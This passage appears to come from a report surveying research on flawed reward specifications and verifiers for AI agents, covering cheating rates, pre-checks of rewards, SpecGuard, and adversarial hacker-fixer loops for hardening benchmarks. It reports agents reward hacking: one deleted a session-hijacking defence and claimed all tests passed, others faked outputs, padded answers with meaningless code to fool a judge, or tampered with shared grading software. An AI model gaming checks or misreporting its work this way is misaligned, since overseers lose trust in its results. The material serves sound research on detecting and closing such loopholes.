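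Other tests of reward hacking give different rates. In the security company Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, the rates are 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to the news site Fakti.bg. In cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, all five models from OpenAI and Anthropic tried to cheat, with a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The rate also depends on the software that runs the model. When Phan and colleagues moved Muse Spark 1.3 from its developer's own agent software to a general-purpose alternative, its average rate rose from 42% to 97%.

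On balance, more capable agents find loopholes more easily, while training and instructions strongly affect whether they use them. A designer can't rely on an agent's weakness or good behaviour to make up for a bad specification, particularly if further training will reward the loophole.

Phan and colleagues caution that a low score on CheatBench shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities they planted. Nor does a low score show that the specification is right. In the benchmark's jigsaw task, the agent has to count the pieces in a picture, but the checker is designed to reject the true count and accept a planted number. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in only 20% of those attempts, although the checker was wrong in every one.

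## How can a specification be checked before any agent attempts the task?

Designers can find some mistakes in a specification before running an agent by scoring imagined outcomes. They list their assumptions, write down some clearly right and clearly wrong outcomes, score them all, and look for wrong outcomes that score as well as right ones. Each assumption suggests at least one wrong outcome to score, in which that assumption is false.

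In the Lego task, suppose both blocks are 4 cm tall and the reward is the height of the red block's bottom face. Using this reward means assuming that the red block stays upright, that it rests on the blue block instead of hanging in the air, and that the arm lets go of it. Most of the wrong outcomes in this table come from supposing that one of these assumptions is false.

| Final position of the red block | Right? | Height of bottom face | Improved reward |
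|---|---|---|---|
| Upright on the blue block, arm clear | Yes | 4 cm | 1 |
| Upright on the table | No | 0 cm | 0 |
| Upside down on the table | No | 4 cm | 0 |
| Upside down on the blue block | No | 8 cm | 0 |
| Held upright, 6 cm above the blue block | No | 10 cm | 0 |
| Upright on the blue block, arm still holding it | No | 4 cm | 1 |

If the reward measures only height, the flipped block on the table scores the same as the finished stack, and two other wrong outcomes score higher. The designer therefore adds the conditions that Krakovna and colleagues list. The improved reward is 1 if the bottom face is at least 3 cm off the table, the top face is above the bottom face, and the bottom face lines up with the top of the blue block. Otherwise it is 0.

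Scoring everything again shows that the flipped block now fails, but a block still in the arm's grip gets the full reward. If the designer wants a stack that stands by itself, the reward needs a fourth condition, that the arm has let go. The table also shows that "lines up" is vague, because a program that checks only whether the red block is directly over the blue one also passes the block held 6 cm too high.

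The list should also include some unusual but correct outcomes, to catch false rejections. For example, an arm might push the blue block across the table and then stack the red one on it. If the program compares the red block's position with where the blue block started, this correct stack scores 0.

A real task has far more than six outcomes worth scoring, and a covering array can help choose which combinations to include.

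### Ranking tests for driving rewards

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, applied this kind of test to other researchers' published rewards for training self-driving cars. Under their rule, a reward should give a higher total score to the journey that people clearly prefer. They compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked.

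They could calculate both scores for nine of the published rewards. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher score.

This mistake is easy to make with numbers that look sensible. Suppose a car earns 1 point per metre and loses 100 points for a collision. On a one-kilometre journey, crashing halfway earns 400 points, while staying parked earns none.

The two rewards that passed this test failed a stricter one, which measures how much risk a reward tolerates. It adds a third outcome, arriving safely, and asks how likely a safe arrival must be before setting off scores as well as staying parked. If G is the total score and p is the probability of arriving, the break-even point is where

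G(parked) = p·G(arrival) + (1 − p)·G(crash)

Suppose a 10 km journey earns 10 points on arrival and −90 points if the car crashes halfway, while staying parked earns 0. Then driving and parking break even when p is 0.9, or nine successful journeys for every crash. That is one crash per 95 km, including the 5 km driven before the crash. To move the break-even point to one crash per million kilometres, the crash would have to score about −1,000,000.

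Knox and colleagues estimated how far drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 travel per collision, and used this as a rough lower limit on the safety society accepts. Even the strictest of the nine rewards would have scored driving above staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as those teenagers. One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.

A huge penalty for crashing could teach an inexperienced agent never to move. Knox and colleagues argue that this is a problem for training and should not change the definition of good driving. The designer could start with an agent that already drives fairly well, or start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the agent improves.

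These are two of eight checks that Knox and colleagues propose. Another is to look for rewards that encourage a particular way of driving instead of a good result, which they found in at least 13 of the 19 papers they reviewed. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. Other checks are to look for missing conditions, such as passenger comfort, and conditions that the reward counts twice, as when it penalises both collisions and the cost of repairs.

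One of the eight checks is whether the designers tuned the reward by trial and error. All eight teams that described their process had done this, adjusting the reward until their agent drove acceptably. Knox and colleagues warn that such a reward may suit only the algorithm and amount of training used during tuning.

The experts who designed the driving rewards overlooked a mistake that a few minutes of arithmetic would have exposed. These rewards come from research published by 2021, so they don't show how good current ones are. In most of the papers, the designers also judged the trained cars by a measure other than the reward, which made it harder to tell whether bad driving came from the reward or from poor training.

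Parked and crashed cars are unusually easy to compare. Most pairs of journeys are harder to compare, for instance when one is faster but involves more hard braking. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the related point that checking by hand whether a reward encourages bad behaviour is impractical in a domain as complex as driving. Complexity therefore seems to make mistakes harder to find, as well as more likely. The review suggests that software which generates dangerous driving scenarios could be a first step towards automating these checks.

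### Measuring the distance between two rewards

A ranking test can show that a reward is wrong, but not how wrong. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proposed Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. If one of them is known to be right, the distance shows how far off the other is, without training an agent.

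Training an agent and watching it is a less reliable way to judge a reward than checking the reward beforehand. The agent may behave badly because training failed, even if the reward is good. It may also behave well under a bad reward until the reward's mistakes affect its choices. Suppose people prefer A to B and B to C, but the reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent chooses A, as people want, but if A later becomes unavailable, it chooses C, the option they like least.

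EPIC first removes differences that cannot change which behaviour is best, such as the potential-based shaping that would have made circling worthless in Coast Runners. For a move from state s to state s′ by action a, it replaces the reward R with

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here γ is the discount on later rewards, and E is an average over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. If a designer adds potential-based shaping to R, the extra terms cancel and C(R) stays the same.

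The second step takes a sample of moves and finds the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards. The distance is

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

It is 0 if the rewards rise and fall together perfectly, about 0.71 if they are unrelated, and 1 if they are exact opposites.

The Lego table illustrates the second step if its six outcomes are the sample and its column of right answers is the correct reward. The correlation between height and the right answer is −0.14, so the distance is about 0.75. By this measure, height is slightly worse than a reward unrelated to stacking. But if the sample had included only the first two rows (the block upright on the blue one and the block upright on the table), the correlation would have been 1 and the distance 0. The comparison reveals the flaw only if the sample includes an outcome where height gives the wrong reward.

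Gleave and colleagues recommend a sample that covers every realistic move, and they collected some of their samples by having an agent act at random. In the Lego task, an arm moving at random would almost never have stacked the blocks, so a sample collected this way would have lacked the right outcome.

They also proved that a small distance limits the harm. If an agent behaves optimally for the wrong reward, its loss under the right reward R is at most

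16K‖R‖D/(1 − γ)

where ‖R‖ is the overall size of R. The factor K is large when the agent often makes moves that are rare in the sample, and if it makes moves that the sample leaves out entirely, there is no guarantee. The guarantee is therefore weakest for an agent that finds an unusual way to earn the reward.

Later work found other problems with EPIC. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC's first step evaluates rewards outside the data they were trained on, where their values may be inaccurate. *STARC* (2023) proves that no measure built like EPIC is sound. Roughly, a small distance does not ensure that the loss is small compared with the gap between the best and worst possible behaviour. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses cases where the designer can sample only a few of the possible moves.

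The main practical obstacle is that EPIC needs a correct reward for comparison, and Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that designers rarely have one outside benchmarks. A designer who had one would usually train the agent on it. The exception is a correct reward that is too expensive to use in training, such as an expert's judgment, which can still be used to check a cheaper one.

### Checking a verifier with known answers

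Most verifiers for language-model agents return a pass or a fail, which makes the scoring table easier to fill in. The reference solution should pass, and so should a version the designer has changed in a way that doesn't matter. A version the designer has slightly damaged should fail, as should an agent that does nothing.

Among these tests, an empty list would have exposed one of the two faulty checkers for the shop's customer list, and a reordered copy of the reference solution would have exposed the other.

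Coding benchmarks commonly combine the two simplest checks, requiring the test suite to fail on the original faulty program and pass with the reference solution. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how much these checks miss.

Researchers asked language models to write tests for 619 programming tasks. They then ran the tests on 82,579 solutions that coding agents had written for the same tasks, an average of about 45 correct and 89 incorrect solutions per task. A test suite counted as fully valid if it failed on the original program, passed on the reference solution, accepted every correct solution and rejected every incorrect one.

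| Model that wrote the tests | Suites that passed the two simple tests | Wrong solutions rejected | Right solutions accepted | Fully valid suites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.3% | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.1% | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2% | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.1% | 80.2% | 40.6% | 6.0% |

Fewer than one in six of the suites by GPT-5.6 Sol that passed the two simple tests were fully valid. The differences among the top three models could be due to chance.

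A suite falls short of full validity if even one of its more than 130 verdicts is wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol's suites caught every wrong solution on 48% of the tasks. If each wrong solution had an independent 11% chance of passing, a suite would almost never catch all 89. The failures were instead concentrated in certain suites, like the clustered errors in the simple model of specification mistakes, presumably because many wrong solutions could pass because of the same gap in the tests.

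False rejections were the bigger problem. On average, GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected half of the correct solutions. A designer who counted only the wrong solutions each suite caught would have ranked this model's tests first in the table.

The results probably make model-written tests look somewhat worse than they are. Lu and colleagues removed tasks that were easy for the models and judged solutions by each benchmark's official tests, which can themselves be wrong. One task involved a Caddy web server setting that accepts several network addresses. Unlike the official tests, GPT-5.6 Sol's tests ignored the order of the addresses and required an error when the setting was empty. The instructions mentioned neither point, so it is unclear which tests were better.

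To limit such disputes, Lu and colleagues first had a language model audit the official tests, then reviewed the results by hand. The audit kept 461 of the 731 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro and rejected the other 37%, slightly more than the 30% that OpenAI considers broken. It kept 110 of 113 tasks in DeepSWE, a benchmark of long engineering jobs that its makers wrote from scratch. If the audit is reliable, the soundness of a task's tests depends more on where the task comes from than on how long it is.

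Making lenient tests stricter can cause new false rejections, as it did with the customer list. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes SWE-ABS, a project that strengthened the tests in SWE-bench Verified, partly by introducing bugs into programs and checking that the tests failed. The researchers then inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 in which new tests depended on particular behaviour of the reference solution. They revised or removed those tests.

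The revised tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 solutions that had previously passed, or about 20%. If most of those rejections are right, the original tests were far too lenient. But the inspection suggests that without human review, about one task in ten would have had at least one unfair test.

### Proving that instructions and tests conflict

Some specifications are impossible to satisfy because the tests contradict the instructions. An agent given such a task may cheat instead of reporting the problem. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) gives an example in which a coding agent was instructed to preserve a defence against session hijacking, but an altered test could pass only without that defence. The agent deleted the defence and reported that all tests passed.

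SpecGuard is a system for finding these conflicts before a coding agent starts. It uses Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs, and works in four steps:

1. A language model reads the instructions and the existing code, but not the tests, and writes a small Lean program that behaves as the instructions require.
2. The model separately translates the tests into Lean, without correcting or judging them.
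3. The model writes a connector, a piece of code that feeds each test's inputs into the program from the first step and compares the output with what the test demands.
4. Lean checks whether at least one test fails. If so, its proof shows that no program can satisfy both translations.

Hiding the tests in the first step matters because a model that saw a faulty test might copy the fault into its version of the instructions.

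In one task, the instructions required a date function to print years with four digits, but somebody had changed a test to expect "001" for the year 1. The connector gave the Lean program the year 1, and the program padded it with zeros to four digits, printing "0001". The connector found that this didn't match the test's "001", and Lean then certified the conflict.

Biyani and Dvijotham tried SpecGuard on 349 coding tasks whose tests they had altered to contradict the instructions, and on the same tasks with the original tests to count false alarms. Some of the conflicts it detected came with a proof, and others only with a program whose output disagreed with the test.

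| Model running SpecGuard | Conflicts detected | With proof | Conflicts missed | Inconclusive | False alarms on original tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0% | 51.1% | 8.1% | 34.9% | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.5% | 47.0% | 4.3% | 25.2% | 3.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 72.8% | 49.6% | 6.6% | 20.6% | 4.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.5% | 47.9% | 8.6% | 33.0% | 12.0% |

The paper's headline figures, 72.8% detected and 51.1% proved, therefore come from different models.

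The paper also emphasises that SpecGuard missed far fewer conflicts than a simpler method, which took the majority verdict from five GPT-5.6 Sol reviews of each task. The simpler method declared 39.8% of the conflicted tasks sound. SpecGuard, using the same model, declared 8.1% sound but was inconclusive on another 34.9%. The simpler method detected slightly more conflicts (60.2%) and raised fewer false alarms (2.3%). SpecGuard's advantages are that it often reports an inconclusive result instead of wrongly declaring a task sound, and that anyone can check its proofs.

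The results depend heavily on how a designer handles inconclusive cases. With GPT-5.6 Sol, treating them as suspect would catch about 92% of the conflicts but also hold back about 24% of the sound tasks.

False alarms would matter more in ordinary use than in the experiment, because probably fewer than half of ordinary tasks contain a contradiction. If 50 tasks in 1,000 did, SpecGuard would flag about 29 of them and 57 of the 950 sound ones at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, so most of its alarms would be false. However, some of the alarms counted as false in the experiment may have been justified, since the original SWE-bench tasks have faults of their own.

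Biyani and Dvijotham also collected 22 real conflicts from software projects on GitHub, each confirmed by a person. Using GPT-5.6 Sol, SpecGuard detected nine of them, eight with proof. It missed one and was inconclusive on 12.

It did worse when the right answer depended on more than the function's inputs. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it proved 63% of conflicts about functions that depend only on their inputs, 51% of those about functions that also depend on a larger software framework, and 25% of those about functions that depend on particular stored data. The rate was lowest, at 18%, for functions with elaborate algorithms, though there were only 15 of them.

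SpecGuard also relies on the instructions being correct. If the instructions and tests omit the same condition, there is no conflict to find. It also does not detect lenient tests, because a program can satisfy both the instructions and a test that checks too little. It addresses only tests that contradict the instructions, and only for behaviour that Lean can express as inputs and outputs.

### A proof covers only the statement proved

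Lean proves that the two translations conflict, but it can't check that they mean the same as the original instructions and tests. In one task about the plotting library Matplotlib, somebody had altered a test to require an error where the instructions called for none. The Lean program could not represent an error, so the connector reported a mismatch without using what the test required, and would have reported one for any test. As Biyani and Dvijotham put it, "the theorem says nothing about the test", although the proof was valid and the verdict happened to be right.

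An annotator with experience in Lean examined 60 of the proofs and judged 52 faithful to the task, two weak and six spurious. The annotator judged all 30 proofs from the two Claude models faithful or nearly so, while Kimi K3 produced four of the six spurious ones.

Biyani and Dvijotham also traced 99 wrong verdicts to their causes. The connector was at fault in 69% of them, the Lean version of the instructions in 20%, and the translation of the tests in 8%. None came from an error in checking the proof.

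The translation is much easier for small tasks. On 187 competition-style problems, Lean could prove that the model's formal specification was equivalent to one written by a human expert in 96% of cases. This fits the idea that a task becomes harder to state correctly as more conditions apply to it, although detecting conflicts in large projects is a different measurement.

The same limit applies to formal verification in general, which usually means proving that a program satisfies a specification. An engineer could prove that a robot's controller always gets the bottom face of a brick more than 3 cm off the table. A controller that flips the brick instead of grasping it would also satisfy that specification. The proof would rule out errors in the controller, but not the designer's error about what counts as grasping.

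### How an agent fooled Gaia2's verifier

Even a verifier that does well on known answers can fail against an agent in training. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of tasks on a simulated phone with apps such as email, messages and a calendar. Its verifier compares each action that changes something, such as sending an email, with a list of correct actions written by human annotators. Details such as which email the agent replied to must match exactly, while a language model judges whether the wording of a message is close enough. The verifier also checks the order and timing of actions where these matter.

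It relies on the stated assumption that there is only one right way to make each change. The agent fails if it uses a different messaging app from the one the annotator used, so the instructions have to make such preferences clear.

Froger and colleagues tested the verifier by altering the correct actions, knowing which changes should alter the verdict and which should not. For example, a verifier of this kind should accept a reworded email but reject one sent to the wrong person. They then had people label 450 real attempts by agents as successes or failures. The verifier agreed with the labels 98% of the time. Of the attempts it accepted, 99% were successes, and it accepted 95% of the successes. A language model working alone from the same criteria agreed with the labels only 72% of the time, and 53% of the attempts it accepted were successes.

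However, an agent trained with an early version of the verifier as its reward learned to fool it. The exploit appeared in tasks where the user only wants information, such as which contact they have the most meetings with. In these tasks, only the final message to the user counts. The agent learned to fill this message with increasingly complicated code that contained no answer, and the language model judge accepted it.

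Froger and colleagues do not say whether they had already run their tests on that version, but they acknowledge that tests based on altered actions "only catch anticipated behaviors" and may not resemble what agents really do. The 450 labelled attempts might not have helped either, because they came from running various models on the benchmark, not from an agent that had learned during training what the judge would accept.

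Someone listing wrong answers to a question about meetings will probably think of the wrong contact, or two contacts instead of one. A message full of meaningless code is much less obvious. Once the researchers had seen it, they stopped the exploit by adding a general check on the style of messages. Fixing the problem was easy compared with anticipating it. To discover such a problem, a designer may need an agent that is trying to earn the reward.

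## What is found when an agent is sent to look for loopholes first?

A designer can look for loopholes like the one in Gaia2 before training reveals them, by giving an agent the task and telling it to earn the reward without doing the work. Each time the agent succeeds, the designer has a false acceptance to study. The method can find lenient tests, which SpecGuard misses.

In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) tried this on 1,860 command-line tasks from five public collections, including Terminal-Bench. They also asked the agent, in each task's instructions, to look for ways to pass the tests without solving the task as intended. After more than 40,000 attempts, 395 tasks looked exploitable, and a more intensive second round confirmed 331 of them.

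In 2,243 of the 3,632 successful attacks, the agent submitted something that passed the tests but contained no real logic. In 1,071, it made up the expected output. Less often, it read the tests or answers, or replaced a system tool that the tests relied on. Some attacks fell into several categories. The most common problem therefore seems to have been that the tests checked too little.

Many tasks had more than one loophole. One task required the agent to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Agents passed it by faking the installed software, the running process, or the tool that reports the resolutions. Blocking one of these loopholes would have left the other two open.

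An attacker can earn a reward without finding a loophole, by doing the task properly. In the second round, a language model judged 1,216 of the 4,848 rewarded attempts to be honest solutions. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 1,027 of these, even though it was asked to cheat.

Two later papers from overlapping teams use the same 3,632 attacks but count the exploitable tasks differently. The papers are *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) and *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026).

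| Paper | Exploitable tasks | Tasks examined | Exploitable in Terminal-Bench 2.0 (of 89) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bercovich and colleagues | 331 | 1,860 | 14 |
| Zhong and colleagues | 323 | 1,968 | 13 |
| Zeng and colleagues | 409 | 1,860 | 47 |

The larger total of 1,968 counts 108 tasks twice because some collections overlap. The rise from 323 to 409 comes entirely from Terminal-Bench and related collections, where the count doubled from 85 to 171. Overall, between a sixth and a little over a fifth of the tasks had a loophole that these attackers could find. The figures for Terminal-Bench 2.0 alone differ too much to be useful.

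### The hacker-fixer loop

After finding a loophole, the designer has to close it without rejecting honest work. Zeng and colleagues automated both steps. To find out whether today's models can prepare tasks for more capable ones, they used a fairly weak model, GPT-5.6 Luna, for most of the work and then tested the results against stronger models.

The procedure has five steps:

1. **Isolate the verifier.** The system runs the reference solution in a disposable copy of the environment and notes which files it changes. From then on, the verifier runs in a separate sandbox and receives only a listed set of output files, so the agent can't directly alter the tests or the tools that run them.
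2. **Attack.** One agent, the hacker, reads the verifier's code and gets up to three attempts to earn the reward without doing the task. A language model judges whether a rewarded attempt was an exploit or an honest solution.
3. **Repair.** Another agent, the fixer, studies the exploit and changes the verifier, the agent's environment or the list of output files. It may not change the instruction.
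4. **Check the repair.** A reviewing model rejects any change that weakens the tests or alters what the task requires. The system then replays known good solutions, which must all still pass. Finally, a fresh agent that has seen only the original instruction must solve the task honestly.
5. **Repeat.** If a repair fails a check, the fixer sees why and tries again. If it passes, the hacker attacks the repaired version. The loop runs for at most 15 rounds, and usually stops early if the hacker's three attempts at a repaired task all fail.

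One task was to fix a program that shuts down a group of worker processes. The program should signal each worker to stop, wait, and then force it to stop if it is still running. The hacker agent found four exploits, one after another, and each broke a different assumption.

| Exploit | Assumption that failed | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Made up the log entries that record a shutdown | A log entry means that a worker stopped | Watch the processes themselves |
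| Changed the stubborn worker so that it stopped when asked | The stubborn worker stays stubborn | Check that it keeps running until just before the deadline |
| Disguised other processes as the workers | A process that looks like a worker is one | Check how each process responds to signals |
| Created substitutes that imitated the tested behaviour | A process that behaves like a worker is the original | Stop the submitted program from altering the original workers |

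The hacker didn't need to disguise a process while fake log entries still worked. An agent looking for reward tends to use the easiest loophole, so a designer who sends an agent to attack a task once and fixes the loophole it used may never see the others.

After the fourth repair, the hacker failed three times and the loop stopped. Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model, had beaten the original verifier in all three attempts when it could read the code. It failed to beat the repaired verifier in all three attempts, but still solved the task honestly every time.

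### How well the repairs held

The main test used 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, which Zeng and colleagues chose because GPT-5.6 Luna could both solve and exploit them. The starting rates therefore don't measure how common loopholes are. Claude Opus 5 made three attempts at each task under each condition.

| Share of attempts by Claude Opus 5 that succeeded | Original task | After isolation | After all repairs |
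|---|---|---|---|
| Attack without extra information | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attack with descriptions of known exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Attack with access to the verifier's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Honest attempt | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

Isolation alone accounted for more than two-thirds of the fall from 69.9% to 12.1%. But it made little difference against an attacker that could read the verifier, probably because isolation protects the tests from tampering without making them more thorough, and an agent that can read the tests can see what they leave out.

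The attacks without extra information are closest to ordinary training, where the agent usually can't read the verifier. In these attacks, at least one of the three attempts succeeded on 17.6% of the repaired tasks, down from 87.3%. The remaining loopholes could still matter, because a training run may make far more than three attempts at a task. With access to the code, Claude Opus 5 succeeded at least once on 71.6% of the repaired tasks.

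The loop also helped on two other collections, though less evenly. KernelBench tasks involve writing faster programs for graphics processors. On 53 of them, the attack rate without extra information fell from 93.1% to zero, but the rate with access to the code fell only from 98.1% to 81.1%. On 155 automatically generated command-line tasks from SETA, the attack rate without extra information fell from 90.1% to 35.1%.

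The rate of honest success fell more on SETA, from 95.3% to 90.3% for Claude Opus 5 and from 92.5% to 84.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some of the lost successes may be new false rejections. Others may be attempts that never fully met the instructions and had passed only because the old tests were lenient, but it's impossible to tell which are which from the rates alone.

The loop cost about $1.45 per task on Terminal-Bench and $4.42 on KernelBench, not counting some of the reviewing and judging. A cheaper method collected up to 15 successful attacks on the isolated version of a task and then made a single repair. When Claude Opus 5 read the verifiers' code, it could still beat 83.3% of their gradings after this method and 63.1% after the full loop, with the same checks on repairs in both cases. But the full loop cost about six times as much, so repeated attacks may not explain the whole difference.

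### Repairs that reject honest work

A fixer can stop every exploit by rejecting every submission. When Zeng and colleagues removed all three checks on repairs, the attack rate with access to the code fell further, from 63.1% to 57.5%, but the honest success rate also fell, from 91.2% to 71.2%.

Replaying known solutions catches only some of these mistakes. In one task, the agent had to write a command-line program that classifies images. The fixer shortened the list of files that reached the verifier, and all 11 known solutions still passed. But the fresh agent wrote a correct program that needed a file that the new list left out. The system rejected the repair, and the fixer added the file.

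In an earlier version of the loop, Zhong and colleagues saved effort on KernelBench by checking each repair only against the reference solution, without a fresh attempt. The fixer blocked a legitimate way of loading compiled code along with the real exploits, and the check missed this because the reference solution did not load code that way.

Models can write tests that the reference solution fails. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had Claude Sonnet 4 write tests to block exploits of coding tasks, then ran them on the reference solutions. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, the reference solution failed 65 (61.9%). For example, one test loaded a module from the wrong place, and another required a function to do the opposite of its documented behavior.

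Rajan also used a language model to predict whether each new test would block the exploit it was written for. Running the tests could check 61 of the predictions that a test would work, and only 31 of those were correct. In the run that did not filter out tests that rejected the reference, the model's predictions implied that seven of eight exploitable tasks had been fixed, but running the tests confirmed only one.

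These figures come from a handful of tasks and an old model. In later work with newer models, Rajan obtained a test that the reference solution passes and the wrong solution fails for 290 of 324 wrong solutions. Models can evidently write useful repair tests, if someone runs each test on both a correct solution and a wrong one.

The hacker-fixer loop tests its repairs on known solutions, but it still relies on a model to judge whether a rewarded attempt was an exploit. The attack rates in the table depend on similar judgments by GPT-5.6 Sol. The error rate of Rajan's judge doesn't apply to these judgments, because that judge had to predict what a test would do. In the original audit, people checked the first 49 tasks with a supposed exploit and found no mistakes, which is some evidence that the judging there was reliable.

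### A stronger attacker finds more loopholes

Zeng and colleagues label a task "robust" when the loop stops because the hacker has failed, but they warn that the label isn't a security guarantee. One KernelBench task received the label after five repairs. Claude Opus 5 then found another exploit, which did the calculation on a processor that the timer wasn't measuring.

Rajan audited 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with two attackers, Claude Sonnet 4 and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, to measure how much the choice of attacker matters. A task counted as exploitable if an attacker's program passed the official tests but behaved differently from the reference solution on at least one input. Both models received the same prompt, which included the first 30 lines of the reference solution. Rajan ran the newer model three times and also tried it without those lines.

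| Attacker | Exploitable tasks | Exploitable on a case the instructions describe |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without the reference | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The tasks and tests stayed the same, so the rise from 22.4% to 57.8% came from changes in the attacker. Repeated runs also found more exploitable tasks, with each run of Claude Sonnet 5.5 finding 28 or 29 and the three runs together finding 35. A designer who reports that a specification withstood an attack should therefore also report which model attacked it, how many times, and what information it had access to.

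The broader count includes some programs that may be correct, because two correct solutions can behave differently on an input that the instructions don't mention, and the reference may do something nobody asked for. The right-hand column counts only differences on cases that the instructions describe. This stricter count also rises steeply with the stronger attacker.

Other apparent exploits were correct solutions. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 could not see the reference, 28 of its 91 passing "exploits" matched it apart from trivial differences in the text. The attacker described one of them as a "minimal true fix". If a bug is small, fixing it may be the easiest way to pass the tests. The model may also have memorised some solutions from its training data.

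Rajan's first version of the paper counted such cases as exploits and reported a rate of 28.6% for Claude Sonnet 4. The rate fell to 22.4% after a comparison with the reference ruled out three of the 14 tasks counted as exploits.

An attack shows what the tests allow, but not what agents do when nobody asks them to cheat. To study that behavior, Rajan examined solutions used to train the coding model SWE-agent-LM-32B. The model's developers had kept these solutions because they passed the tests.

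Rajan compared 873 solutions from a real training set with the reference solutions by running both. About 19.4% behaved differently on a case the instructions described. A language model reviewed these and judged that 6.9% of the 873 were wrong, while others differed in harmless ways, such as the order of their output. A second model judged that about 10% were wrong. No person checked these verdicts, but they suggest that lenient tests had let a noticeable number of wrong solutions into the training set.

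### A single flaw that affects every task

So far, the attackers have mostly worked on one task at a time. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, instead looked for flaws in the software that runs and grades a whole benchmark. Their coding agent, BenchJack, reads this software, finds where the grader relies on anything the tested model controls, and searches for eight known kinds of flaw. It then writes an exploit that has to work in an ordinary run of the benchmark, using only information and actions available to the tested model.

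The team, from the University of California, Berkeley, tried BenchJack on ten widely used benchmarks. It reported 219 flaws and produced exploits that earned near-perfect scores on nine of the ten without solving any tasks. On the tenth, AgentBench, the score was below 90%.

The most damaging flaws were of two kinds. In some benchmarks, the agent and the grader shared an environment, so the agent could interfere with the grading. In others, the grader relied on a report that the agent could alter. On SWE-bench Verified, for instance, a submission could change how the testing software reported its results.

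Most flaws affected either one task or every task in the benchmark, so the total of 219 is a poor measure of how exploitable each benchmark was. A flaw in the shared software exposes every task regardless of its complexity, and writing the instructions carefully won't help.

This approach explains why BenchJack could exploit nearly all of Terminal-Bench, while the teams that attacked it task by task found loopholes in 13 to 47 of its 89 tasks. Those teams could not read the verifier, and Bercovich and colleagues describe the teams' exploits as specific to each task. Rajan's 57.8% and BenchJack's near-perfect score on SWE-bench Verified also measure different things, because Rajan was looking for wrong code that the tests accept, whereas BenchJack could exploit how the benchmark ran the tests.

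Wang and colleagues then had a coding agent repair the benchmarks. The original exploits almost always stopped working, but BenchJack found new ones when it attacked again. Only four of the repairs cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half, and most tasks on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained exploitable. The team attributes this to the basic design of such benchmarks, describing the flaws as "design choices to be undone".

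Four better-designed benchmarks went through up to three rounds of attack and repair. The share of exploitable tasks fell below 10% on all four, and to zero on OSWorld and WebArena, which test agents on desktop software and websites. These figures cover only exploitable tasks, so they don't show whether the repaired graders also began to reject legitimate work.

The hacker-fixer loop starts with isolation, which moves the grader out of the agent's reach. This changes the design, and the need for such a change is also why BenchJack's repairs failed on some benchmarks. Once the grader is isolated, later repairs can deal mainly with what the tests check.

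### What it takes to repair a large benchmark

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a much more thorough repair by people and models together. The team, from Scale AI and Reflection AI, revised the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, repairing 391 and discarding 89, which together make up 66% of the tasks.

That is more than twice the roughly 30% that OpenAI considered broken, but the two figures measure different things. Dan and colleagues counted every task for which they changed a task-specific file. For 223 of the repaired tasks, they changed only grading files, often to stop the verifier from running unrelated tests. Many of these tasks may have worked well enough before.

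Automated audits did much of the initial searching. In one, a language model compared each task's instructions with its tests and reference solution. In another, strong agents attempted every task, and a model examined each failure to decide whether the agent or the task was at fault. The second audit flagged 39 tasks that the first had missed. Some faults showed up only when an agent wrote a reasonable solution and the tests rejected it.

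The two audits flagged 200 tasks, and 23 software engineers spent 404 hours, about two hours per task, judging whether the flags were right. An earlier round, in which engineers revised 387 tasks, may have taken further time. The engineers judged the flags on 45 of the 200 tasks to be mistaken. Most of these flags were for instructions that supposedly gave away the solution.

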